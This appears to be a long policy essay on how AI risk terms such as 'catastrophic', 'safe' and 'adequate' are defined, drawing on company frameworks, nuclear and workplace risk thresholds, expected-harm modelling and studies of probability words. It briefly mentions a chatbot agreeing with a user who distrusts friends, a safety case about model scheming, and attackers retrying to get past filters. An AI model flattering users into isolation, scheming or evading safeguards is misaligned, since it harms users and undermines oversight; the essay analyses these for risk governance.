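Some of the chatbot's 104 victims were gravely ill and would have died whatever it told them. If three-quarters of the 104 would have died anyway, the chatbot caused only 26 additional deaths. It is deadlier than the gas leak only if fewer than 44 would have died anyway. The chatbot may also have saved other users by sending them to hospital early, and whoever counts the deaths has to decide whether to subtract those lives from the total.

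| Way of counting | Chatbot | Gas leak |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the largest single incident | 1 | 60 |
| Deaths in the year | 104 | 60 |
| Added deaths, if three-quarters of the chatbot's victims would have died anyway | 26 | 60 |
| Expected deaths next year, if nothing changes and a leak has a 10% chance | 104 | 6 |

The last row attributes all 104 deaths to the chatbot. In practice, it is hard to establish what share of them would not have happened without it. Li and colleagues point out that if someone becomes more isolated while using an AI assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, or the person may have turned to it out of loneliness, or both.

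AI companies increasingly use *marginal risk*, the difference between the risk with a system and the risk under some baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends it where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, as long as companies state the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in fatal heart attacks would mean far more additional deaths than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks.

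Whether a harm counts depends on the baseline. OpenAI asks whether someone could already have caused the harm with the tools available in, for example, 2021. Several other companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so each could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to another company's. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, this could weaken standards across the industry.

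Comparing each new model only with the previous one can hide a large increase in risk. Suppose attackers kill 100 people a year without AI, and each of five successive models raises the annual toll by 20. Each comparison would show just 20 more deaths a year, even though the five models together had doubled the toll to 200. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of this "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total risk rises without anyone detecting it.

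SB 53 partly avoids the problem. It excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model behind most chatbots. If a developer's model explains how to make a nerve agent, the risk is excluded if a library book gives the same instructions, but not if only a rival's chatbot does. The law also excludes harm from a model combined with other software, unless the model materially contributed to the harm.

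The remaining exclusion, for lawful activity of the federal government, is unrelated to baselines. If the US military lawfully used a model in an operation that killed 500 people, none of those deaths would count, even if all 500 would otherwise have lived. The reason may be that American states have little power over federal agencies. A scientific panel that borrowed California's definition would be measuring harm with an exclusion that may only reflect the limits of a state's authority.

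### Should AI safety mean catastrophic harm only?

People who study AI disagree about whether harms like the chatbot's belong to "AI safety". In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) criticise what they call the *Catastrophic Conception*, the view that the field deals exclusively or primarily with catastrophic harms from future AI systems. They find this view in research papers and organisations' mission statements. They defend the *Safety Conception*, the view that a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. This includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation as well as on terrorism and runaway AI.

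One of the two main arguments against the Catastrophic Conception is that it describes the field badly. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods work the same way whatever the size of the harm. For example, language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because both are in the text they learned from. Some predicted catastrophes, such as AI permanently undermining democracy, are larger versions of harms that other researchers already study.

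They also argue that the narrow definition leads to more harm. It gives research on present harms lower priority before anyone has compared its merits with those of other work, and it keeps people who understand those harms out of political discussions about safety. It also favours insiders. If two teams run similar experiments on a current model, only the team that presents its results as a lesson about future systems will count as doing safety research. And it lets companies talk about distant catastrophes while resisting regulation of what they sell today.

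Critics may worry that catastrophes would get less attention under the broad definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that catastrophes would only lose their automatic priority. If preventing them reduces harm more than other work does, they will still come first. (The two philosophers suspect that it does not.)

The first argument is convincing, but the second is weaker because it compares the narrow definition with an ideal community that ranks every project by how much harm it can be expected to prevent. No other way of choosing projects could be expected to prevent more harm than that. Real funders have to guess, and their guesses may be biased toward problems with quick and visible results. If so, reserving some money for catastrophes could prevent more harm than open competition would.

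The broad definition also leaves out much research on power and legitimacy, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini think questions about who should hold power are not naturally questions about reducing harm. Neither definition counts loss of political control as bad in itself, even under a kind and competent ruler.

### The case for a narrow focus

The best reason to give catastrophes their own category is that visible problems tend to get more attention. A safety team that also handles complaints about rude or biased chatbots will get new ones every day, with screenshots, but it will get no such reports about a pandemic that hasn't happened. OpenAI's high bar for severe harm serves the same purpose as a separate category.

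*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that older high-risk industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, but that some AI harms might be irreversible or global and leave no chance to learn. Shah and colleagues limit their paper to severe risks for the same reason, while granting that other risks are important.

A further reason is that existing law handles smaller harms better than the largest disasters. SB 53's duties add to those in other laws, so if a chatbot causes deaths that don't count as "catastrophic", the victims' families can still sue the company and regulators can still act. But a company that helped start a pandemic that killed a million people could never compensate the families, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to prevent one.

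These arguments support special rules for catastrophes, but they don't show that "safety" or "severe" should refer only to them. Courts are good at dealing with an identifiable event and a defendant who caused it, but much worse at dealing with harm that many companies cause a little at a time. Anyone who wants to focus on what existing law neglects therefore has a reason to include gradual harm too.

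### Catastrophes that build up

Gradual harm might also end in catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. A *decisive* catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligent system seizes the resources that people need to live. This is the usual picture. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, defines an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". In an *accumulative* catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

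Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, but does not give it a probability. In it, fake videos and tailored propaganda have ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Governments are too distrusted to coordinate and fail to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

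When each harm makes the next one worse, the total damage can be greater than the sum of the harms taken separately. As a toy model, suppose a society can absorb any shock of up to 100 units, and each of eight disruptions, 10 units in size, lowers that limit by 10. The limit is now 20, so a shock of 30, which would have done little lasting damage at the start, makes the society collapse. Someone who judged the nine events one at a time would see none larger than 30 units, well below the original limit.

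Kasirzadeh responds to an objection historians might raise, that humanity has survived earlier collapses of civilisation, by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected and pointing to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast trouble spreads, but the world recovered, so the example is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as a reason to build better monitoring, though it is not yet clear what to measure.

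If Kasirzadeh is right that such a catastrophe is possible, a single-incident rule would apply very late. The attack on the power grids could count under SB 53, but the years of propaganda, surveillance and lost jobs that made it so destructive mostly would not. Li and colleagues find a similar gap in how companies test AI systems. An assistant might keep agreeing with a user who suspects that friends can't be trusted, and each answer could look kind and harmless when reviewed alone. Testing single answers therefore can't show that the assistant is safe for daily use over a year. Li and colleagues add that long use isn't harmful in itself, and cite research in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness.

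A law may still need the single-incident rule, because developers have to know when their duties begin. Kasirzadeh proposes keeping such rules and adding to them. Central bodies would oversee the most advanced AI to prevent sudden catastrophes. Regulators in each sector would look for damage that builds up and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

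## "Safe" and "adequate": when protection is enough

Suppose two engineers inspect a dam above a town. They agree that it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, that a failure would kill about 500 people, and that 500 deaths would be a catastrophe. One engineer calls the dam safe and the other doesn't, because they disagree about how great a chance of that harm the town should have to accept. The word "catastrophic" rests on a different judgement, about how much harm is a lot, and the engineers agree on that.

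In other words, they have chosen different values of *τ*, the amount of danger that people will tolerate in something they call safe. Safeguards are "adequate" if they reduce the danger to *τ*. Someone who has tested a safeguard thoroughly knows how well it works, but can't say whether it is adequate without a value for *τ*.

### Safety as acceptable risk

William Lowrance, an American scientist, gave the best-known definition in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976): "A thing is safe if its risks are judged to be acceptable." Lowrance separated measuring risk from judging safety, two activities that people often confuse. Measuring risk is scientific work, even when the results are uncertain, while judging safety is a personal or political decision about whether people should accept the risk. A thing can therefore stop being safe without changing. A car built in 1955 without seat belts protects its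 driver as well as it did then, but few people would now call it safe.

Some researchers hoped to find the acceptable level of risk by observing which risks people already tolerate. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the risks and benefits of various activities and concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from imposed ones with similar benefits. This method assumes that people approve of the risks they tolerate, but a miner may tolerate a dangerous job only because no other is on offer. *Acceptable Risk* (1981), by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, argues that people accept a risk only as part of an option, whose benefits, costs and alternatives also matter. A patient may accept a 1 in 100 chance of dying in an operation for a fatal disease and refuse the same chance in cosmetic surgery. If this is right, no single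 value of *τ* will suit every decision.

The philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson argue in *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006) that safety depends on how well the risk is known as well as how low it is. Suppose doctors estimate that each of two vaccines causes a serious reaction in one person per million. A hundred million people have had the first vaccine. Only 3,000 have had the second, with no serious reactions, and its estimated rate rests mostly on its similarity to older vaccines. If its true rate were 1 in 1,000, a trial of that size would still have had a 5% chance of finding no serious reactions. On their account, the second vaccine is less safe, although the estimated risk is the same.

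A follower of Lowrance can reply that the older definition already has room for uncertainty, because people may refuse to accept a risk on the grounds that nobody understands it well. That seems right, but only if the people deciding whether to accept the risk know how good the evidence is. A minister who is told that an AI system's risk is "low", but not how many tests support that rating, can't make the judgement that either definition requires.

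### How older fields fixed the words

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, and OSHA reasoned that since nobody knew of a safe level of exposure to a carcinogen, the limit should be as low as was feasible for industry. Oil companies sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck the rule down by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality of four that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". He noted that driving a car and breathing city air carry some risk, yet few people would call either unsafe. Before lowering the limit, OSHA had to show that the existing one left workers facing a significant risk.

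Stevens gave two examples to illustrate "significant". He wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant. But if regularly breathing petrol fumes had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well call that risk significant. These figures differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left OSHA to choose a point between them. He wrote that the agency needed substantial evidence for its estimate of the risk, but that its choice of what to call significant would rest largely on policy. This is close to Lowrance's distinction. OSHA then estimated the risk and in 1987 set the limit at 1 part per million again.

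Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, an American nuclear plant must provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety. Congress didn't define the phrase, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has never put a number on it. In practice, the commission presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it complies with the commission's regulations. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the commission may not consider cost when it decides what is adequate, though it may when it requires protection beyond that level.

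The commission did put numbers on a different standard, the safety goals it published in 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. A parallel goal limits the risk of fatal cancer to 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Americans at the time had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal comes to about 1 in 2 million. A plant that misses a goal isn't automatically breaking the law. Comparison with familiar risks makes the goals easy to understand, but accident statistics can't show why the limit should be a thousandth rather than a hundredth of those risks.

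Britain has gone furthest in publishing limits. Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explain what level of risk it considered tolerable. The HSE did so in 1988 and extended its approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A risk above an upper limit is intolerable except in extraordinary circumstances, and a risk below a much lower limit is "broadly acceptable". Operators must reduce risks between the two limits until further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. The HSE calls these risks "tolerable", meaning that people live with them for the sake of some benefit and expect somebody to keep working on them.

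| Who set the figure | What it marks | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court plurality, 1980 | A risk that a reasonable person might well call significant | 1 in 1,000 |
| Supreme Court plurality, 1980 | A risk that is clearly not significant | 1 in a billion |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1986 | Goal for prompt deaths near a plant | 0.1% of other accident risks, or about 1 in 2 million a year |
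| HSE, 1988 and 2001 | Limit of tolerable risk for workers | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| HSE, 1988 and 2001 | Limit of tolerable risk for the public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| HSE, 1988 and 2001 | Broadly acceptable risk | 1 in a million a year |
| HSE, 2001 | Limit for one accident that kills 50 people or more | 1 in 5,000 a year |

Except for the last row, the figures are chances of death for one person. The HSE based its limit for workers on the risks that people in the most dangerous ordinary jobs already faced. It made the limit for the public ten times stricter because the public benefits less from the risk and has less choice about it. It added the last row because a large accident alarms people more than the same number of deaths in separate accidents. The chance that the dam above the town fails is half the limit in that row, so the risk is tolerable, but the operator must still make the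 dam safer if that can be done at reasonable cost.

Public bodies chose these numbers, published them and gave some reasons for them. People can dispute the numbers, but an engineer who calls a plant "tolerable" can say which figure the word refers to.

### Who decides for AI, and against what

OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* to hold back a model with dangerous capabilities until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The phrase seems to mean "reduce enough", since a risk that is literally minimised is already as small as possible. The company's staff list the ways in which a release could lead to severe harm, choose safeguards for each, and set how effective each safeguard must be. An internal group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then assesses the remaining risk. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards.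 OpenAI's top management makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

The framework's chapter on safeguards gives no figure for how much risk may remain. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The thresholds of effectiveness don't resolve this, because even if a filter met its threshold by blocking 95% of dangerous requests, somebody would still have to decide whether the other 5% were tolerable.

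What counts as sufficient can also change with the behaviour of rivals. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Even under these conditions, safeguards that were once inadequate could become adequate because a competitor released a model.

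In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for regulators, OpenAI uses the phrase "acceptable levels" instead. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, the company will not release the model unless further measures "sufficiently minimize" it. The two phrases therefore depend on each other for their meaning, and neither comes with a number. More usefully, OpenAI undertakes to write down why it considers a risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. It also applies safety margins. For example, it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, which is the kind of allowance for ignorance that Möller, Hansson and Peterson want.

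Anthropic used to make a firmer promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic still committed to keeping risks "below acceptable levels", which it defined by a list of measures rather than a number. For instance, a model that could help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction needed safeguards robust to persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic chose the measures after weighing the risks and benefits of developing such models, and it judged for itself whether it had met them.

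The current policy, version 3.4, no longer contains that commitment. Anthropic explains that the total risk depends on every developer, and if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It now recommends, as a standard for the whole industry, that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. For known chemical and biological weapons, the argument must show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee that it will, and it doesn't commit to following all its industry-wide recommendations alone.

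Anthropic publishes regular risk reports that explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. In some circumstances outside experts must review the report and publish their criticisms, but they can't block a release.

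Fischhoff and colleagues might welcome the change, since Anthropic now considers an option's benefits as well as its risks when deciding whether to accept it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. But large enough expected benefits could justify almost any risk, and Anthropic, which estimates both, also earns money from the release. It could cap the risk by weighing costs and benefits only below a fixed limit, as Britain's approach does.

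Much of the reasoning is still in words rather than numbers. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes the claims that "expected harm from known misalignment is low" and that catastrophic harm from one kind of undetected misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Two readers could accept both claims and still disagree about whether to release the model, because "low" and "somewhat likely" don't specify how much risk remains or how much anyone should tolerate.

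The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a value of *τ*. Companies can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs must document in advance how it will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. The criteria are usually measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The company must justify its criteria, add a safety margin, and proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, has published a template for these documents, with a section headed "Risk acceptance determination".

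So the company decides here too, using its own criteria. The Code requires it to explain how those criteria ensure that risks are acceptable, but doesn't define "acceptable". Written criteria are better than nothing, because a company can't quietly loosen them after a disappointing test result, and the Commission's AI Office can question the company about them. But they are much weaker than a public limit, because two companies could follow the Code faithfully and tolerate very different risks.

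Safety cases, which argue that a system is "acceptably safe", can also leave the threshold undefined. In Britain's nuclear industry, the operator writes the case and a regulator with published limits decides whether to accept it, whereas an AI developer usually does both. DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, from April 2026, found that the case gave no threshold for "severe harm". Readers therefore can't tell which outcomes the case rules out, which they need to know before they can judge whether the chance of those outcomes is small enough.

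Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that no established mechanism exists to validate developers' decisions about acceptable risk before they release a model. A developer's judgement may still be cautious. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthropic was willing in this case, but it can also decide for itself when its protection is adequate again, and outsiders would have no agreed standard by which to object.

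Anthropic writes in its current policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate.

### A worked case: from 100 deaths to 5

Whether protection is enough depends heavily on the tolerance for risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose that attackers in a country of 60 million people make ten attempts a year to use an AI model in an attack. Without safeguards, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success kills 1,000 people. The company then adds safeguards that stop 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

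Expected deaths a year are the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the deaths per success:

- without safeguards, 10 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 100
- with safeguards, 10 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5

The safeguards have prevented 95 expected deaths a year. Whether they are adequate depends on which of the tolerances below applies. The last column gives the share of otherwise successful attacks that the safeguards would have to stop to meet each one.

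| Tolerance | Met without safeguards? | Met with safeguards? | Share they must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 expected deaths a year (a 1 in a million chance for the average person) | No | Yes | 40% |
| 30 expected deaths a year (1 in 2 million, as in the US nuclear goal) | No | Yes | 70% |
| 5 expected deaths a year | No | Yes, exactly | 95% |
| 1 expected death a year | No | No | 99% |
| A 1 in 5,000 chance a year of an attack that kills at least 50 (the HSE's figure) | No | No | 99.8% |
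| No risk at all | No | No | 100% |

The first and fifth rows both use British figures and give opposite answers. Averaged over 60 million people, five deaths a year are a 1 in 12 million chance each, well within what the HSE calls broadly acceptable. But five a year is only an average. In almost every year nobody dies, and about once in 200 years an attack kills 1,000 people. The HSE's limit for large accidents is once in 5,000 years, so the attack is 25 times too frequent. (The HSE wrote that limit for single industrial sites, and the US commission wrote its goal for people living near a reactor. Applying either to a whole country is a stretch, which is one reason why AI needs tolerances of its own.)

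The size of the population also matters. If the attackers targeted only one city of 500,000 people, five expected deaths a year would mean a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of death for each resident, ten times the broadly acceptable level, even though the safeguards were no weaker.

The safeguards make attacks rarer but no less deadly, so a company could truthfully report both that its model poses a risk of catastrophic harm and that its safeguards are adequate.

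"Stop 95%" is less clear than it sounds. The example assumes that the safeguards work equally well against attackers who would have succeeded, but the most capable attackers are likely to be the best at getting round a filter. If the safeguards stop 95% of all attempts but only half of those that would have succeeded, expected deaths are 50 a year. Repeated attempts also raise expected deaths. If a filter catches 95% of tries, each independently, and every attacker can try 20 times, 64% of them will get past it at least once, and expected deaths are 64 a year. A company that measured its filter on single requests would report the same 95% in all these cases.

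The total risk also depends on other developers. If ten companies each released a model with this level of risk, and each attracted its own attackers, expected deaths across the country would be 50 a year. Each company might be within a tolerance of five, even though the total was ten times that. Somebody would have to set a tolerance for the total and divide it among the companies, which no single company can do.

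### Translating company thresholds into expected harm

The calculation above is a small version of a method that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposed in July 2026 for expressing companies' different thresholds in one unit, expected harm per year. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm "at severe scale" and OpenAI's depends on what a model can do, so the same model might cross one and not the other. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. Outsiders could compare the companies' thresholds if they were all stated in dollars of expected harm per year.

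The researchers divide cybercrime into ten kinds of attack and estimate for each the number of attempts, the chance of success and the loss per success. For phishing, they start from 80 million attempts a year without AI. They assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add another 20%, that 12% of the added attempts would succeed and that each success would cost $10,000. That makes $19.2 billion a year. The ten kinds together come to $67.9 billion if the public can use the model through the company's service. They then adjust the total for other forms of access:

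| Who can use the model | Modelled extra harm a year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with the model free to download | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the company's service | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff only | under $0.01 billion |

The benchmark for these totals is $1 billion a year. To meet it, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them, since $1 billion is about 1.5% of $67.9 billion. Safeguards that stopped 95% of the harm, as in the invented case, would leave $3.4 billion a year, which exceeds the benchmark.

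This improves on "sufficiently minimize" because it turns adequacy into a target that an auditor could check, for example by measuring how often impostors get through user vetting. It also shows that a model can't be safe or unsafe by itself, since the same capabilities do far more damage when the public can use them than when only a few vetted users can.

The results are much less reliable than the method. The researchers chose most of the inputs themselves, as they say repeatedly, and adjusted the ten baselines until they added up to an outside estimate of $500 billion for global cybercrime. That estimate has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every result rises and falls with it. The figures for how much each form of access reduces the harm have no source. The model also leaves out any help AI gives defenders. The researchers estimate the chance that an attack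 on a large company's network succeeds at 60% from a simulated 32-step attack, and at 8.4% from multiplying the chances of success at each stage. They use the higher estimate and don't resolve the discrepancy.

They argue that public access exceeds the benchmark despite all these changes. That is true when each change is made separately. Even if defenders used AI to cancel out all the extra phishing, fraud and other low-skill crime, $18.25 billion would remain. But an unlikely, though not absurd, combination of changes would meet the benchmark. Adding the 8.4% estimate reduces the remainder to about $2.8 billion, and also using the lowest figure for global cybercrime reduces it to under $0.6 billion.

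The total hardly depends on how dangerous the model is. By the researchers' figures, a model that failed every run of the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, almost all of it from low-skill crime. Either companies had been tolerating fifty times too much risk for some time, or $1 billion is the wrong benchmark. The researchers propose that a company must strengthen its safeguards once a model completes the simulated attack even one time, a simpler trigger that doesn't rely on the dollar figures. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two, while no model before 2026 had done so.

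The benchmark, taken from California's threshold for a catastrophic incident, is the weakest part. The researchers acknowledge that they are applying a figure for one incident to a yearly total made up mostly of small thefts. The threshold also doesn't establish how much harm is tolerable, since a legislature can call a $1 billion disaster catastrophic without agreeing to accept $900 million of extra crime every year. The method can show what a given tolerance requires of a company's safeguards, but somebody still has to decide how much harm to tolerate.

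Expected harm doesn't suit every risk. The researchers found no way to model the harm from AI that speeds up AI research. They suggest a limit on the pace of progress instead, set at five times the past trend for at least three months. They estimate that Mythos Preview reached about 2.7 times the trend. For biological weapons, they keep the formula but give no figure. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to observe how many people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Specialists could estimate a range for the chance of success at each stage, from choosing a pathogen to releasing it, but nobody could check those estimates against past attacks the way insurers check theirs against past burglaries.

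## How readers understand the words

An author may have a clear threshold in mind for "severe" or "safe", but readers can apply a different one, or draw a conclusion that the author never intended. Psychologists have studied some of these misreadings for decades, mostly in medicine, weather forecasting and climate science. For AI, the main evidence comes from comparing official texts with published summaries of them. Four misreadings matter most for AI risk findings:

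| Misreading | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a worse harm as a more likely one | A reader takes "possible" to mean a higher chance because the harm would be terrible | Many experiments on health, weather and climate, with some exceptions; apparently none on AI |
| Applying the wrong threshold | A reader thinks only deaths count towards a "catastrophic" risk, when serious injuries count too | Clear errors in published summaries of AI texts; their effect on readers is unknown |
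| Treating "not shown to be unsafe" as "safe" | Testers find no dangerous ability in a model, and a reader concludes that it has none | A trial on drug approval found something similar; conjecture for AI |
| Treating a description as a recommendation | A panel calls a risk severe, and a minister thinks the panel wants a ban | Some suggestive headlines; otherwise conjecture |

### Worse harms seem more likely

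When a doctor says that a patient will "possibly" develop an illness, people tend to take "possibly" to mean a higher chance for a serious illness than for a milder one that is equally common. Psychologists call this the *severity effect*. Elke Weber and Denis Hilton found it in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), in which 85 undergraduates put numbers on probability words in statements about health.

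Severe and mild events usually differ in their *base rate*, which is how often they happen, so the effect of severity is hard to isolate. *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* reports that both professional weather forecasters and students read words such as "possible" as a higher chance when the event was a common one. In 2011 Adam Harris and Adam Corner avoided this problem by changing an event's consequences but not the event. Participants read that a rise in sea level was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". They took those words to mean a higher probability if the rise would make an island disappear than if high cliffs protected the island.

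Researchers disagree about why people take words such as "possibly" to mean a higher chance when the event is severe. Weber and Hilton suggested that worry about a severe event draws people's attention to higher probabilities. Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, argue that listeners suspect the speaker is being tactful. A doctor who is nearly certain that a patient will go deaf may say "possibly" to soften the news, so the patient assumes the real chance is higher.

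To test this, they asked 810 adults in France to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and then the same for deafness. The two conditions are about equally common there. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought, then said whether the doctor was unsure or was breaking the news tactfully. The table gives the average of the probabilities participants thought fitted best.

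| What participants thought the doctor was doing | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing uncertainty | 57% (669 people) | 55% (324 people) |
| Being tactful | 71% (141 people) | 74% (486 people) |
| All participants | 59% | 67% |

In each of the first two rows, the figures for the two conditions are close. The overall eight-point gap arises because 60% of participants heard tact in the remark about deafness and only 17% heard it in the remark about insomnia. If 17% had heard tact in both, the average for deafness would have been about 58%, and the gap would have disappeared.

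The result is not conclusive, because participants chose between uncertainty and tact as explanations after rating the probabilities. Some may have picked a high number out of worry and then chosen the explanation that fit it. Tact also seems a poor explanation for the answers about the island, where nobody was giving the participants bad news about themselves.

A third explanation is that people lean towards the less harmful mistake. If a forecaster overestimates the chance of a deadly flood, some people evacuate for nothing, but if the forecaster underestimates it, people may drown. Someone unsure whether the chance is 20% or 40% therefore has a reason to say 40%. If this explanation is right, experts would inflate likelihoods too. Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) tested this on 363 weather professionals in Southeast Asia in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*.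 They told the participants the numerical chance of an impact and asked them to mark a warning on a grid, with four levels of likelihood on one side and four levels of severity, from "minimal" to "severe", on the other.

Overall, participants chose a higher likelihood level for severe impacts than for minor ones with the same numerical chance, even though they could record severity separately. When the same people later translated warnings back into numbers, they also gave higher figures for severe impacts. The effect can therefore occur twice, first when an expert chooses a word for a number and again when a reader chooses a number for that word. Participants seemed mostly unaware of it. When researchers asked them directly which warning they would give, no more than 32% in any country chose to raise the likelihood for a severe impact.

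The results varied a lot between countries, though. In the pilot study, the effect appeared in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. In the main study, it appeared in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in the Philippines or Malaysia. Liefgreen and colleagues tentatively suggest that language may be part of the reason, since the Malaysian and Filipino participants did not take the survey in their first language.

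Some medical evidence suggests the opposite. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how laypeople interpret probability words. On average, people put the chance of a "rare" severe event at 10.1% and of a "rare" mild one at 14.1%. For "common" events, the averages were 43.1% for severe and 50.5% for mild. Each average comes from only three studies, and the margins of error overlap. A likely reason is that patients expect severe side effects to be rarer than mild ones, and this expected base rate outweighs the severity effect.

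The two influences would also conflict in a finding about an AI catastrophe. No such catastrophe has happened, which should lower readers' estimates of its probability, but the outcome would be terrible, which should raise them. No experiment on AI findings appears to have measured which influence is stronger. Readers may also allow for tact. An official who knows that 40 experts from different countries had to agree on a text may suspect that "may" is a diplomatic way of saying "probably will". This is a guess, but officials who regularly read negotiated documents have good reason to think this way.

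Replacing the words with numbers wouldn't remove the problem completely. Windschitl and Weber found that people given a precise forecast such as "70%" still felt more or less certain depending on the context.

### "Could be severe" as the worst case

The safety report says some emerging risks "could be severe if they materialise", and the word "could" may affect how large a harm readers imagine.

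*Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of research on such words, describes an experiment in which participants learned that 100 batteries had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours in a test. When asked how long a battery *will* last, people answered 1.5 hours, and when asked how long one *can* last, they answered 3.5 hours. They gave 2.5 hours as a *likely* duration, although few batteries may have lasted exactly that long.

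If readers treat "could" like "can", they will take "severe" in the safety report as the upper end of what might happen. A writer who meant that severe harm was the typical result would then sound less worried than intended. These readers still won't know how bad the upper end is, because the report names no outcome in that sentence. They also have no agreed scale for "severe" like the hours the researchers asked about.

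### Words that regulators have already defined

Drug leaflets show that readers can misunderstand words even when they have official definitions. Years ago, European regulators gave exact meanings to the words that leaflets use for how often side effects occur. A "rare" side effect affects between 0.01% and 0.1% of patients, and a "common" one affects between 1% and 10%. Andreadis and colleagues found that laypeople took "rare" to mean about 10% on average and "common" about 59%. Individual answers for "rare" ranged from 0% to 80%. In two studies with 1,053 participants, about 70% of interpretations fell outside the official range, and it made little difference whether the leaflet called the side effect mild or severe.

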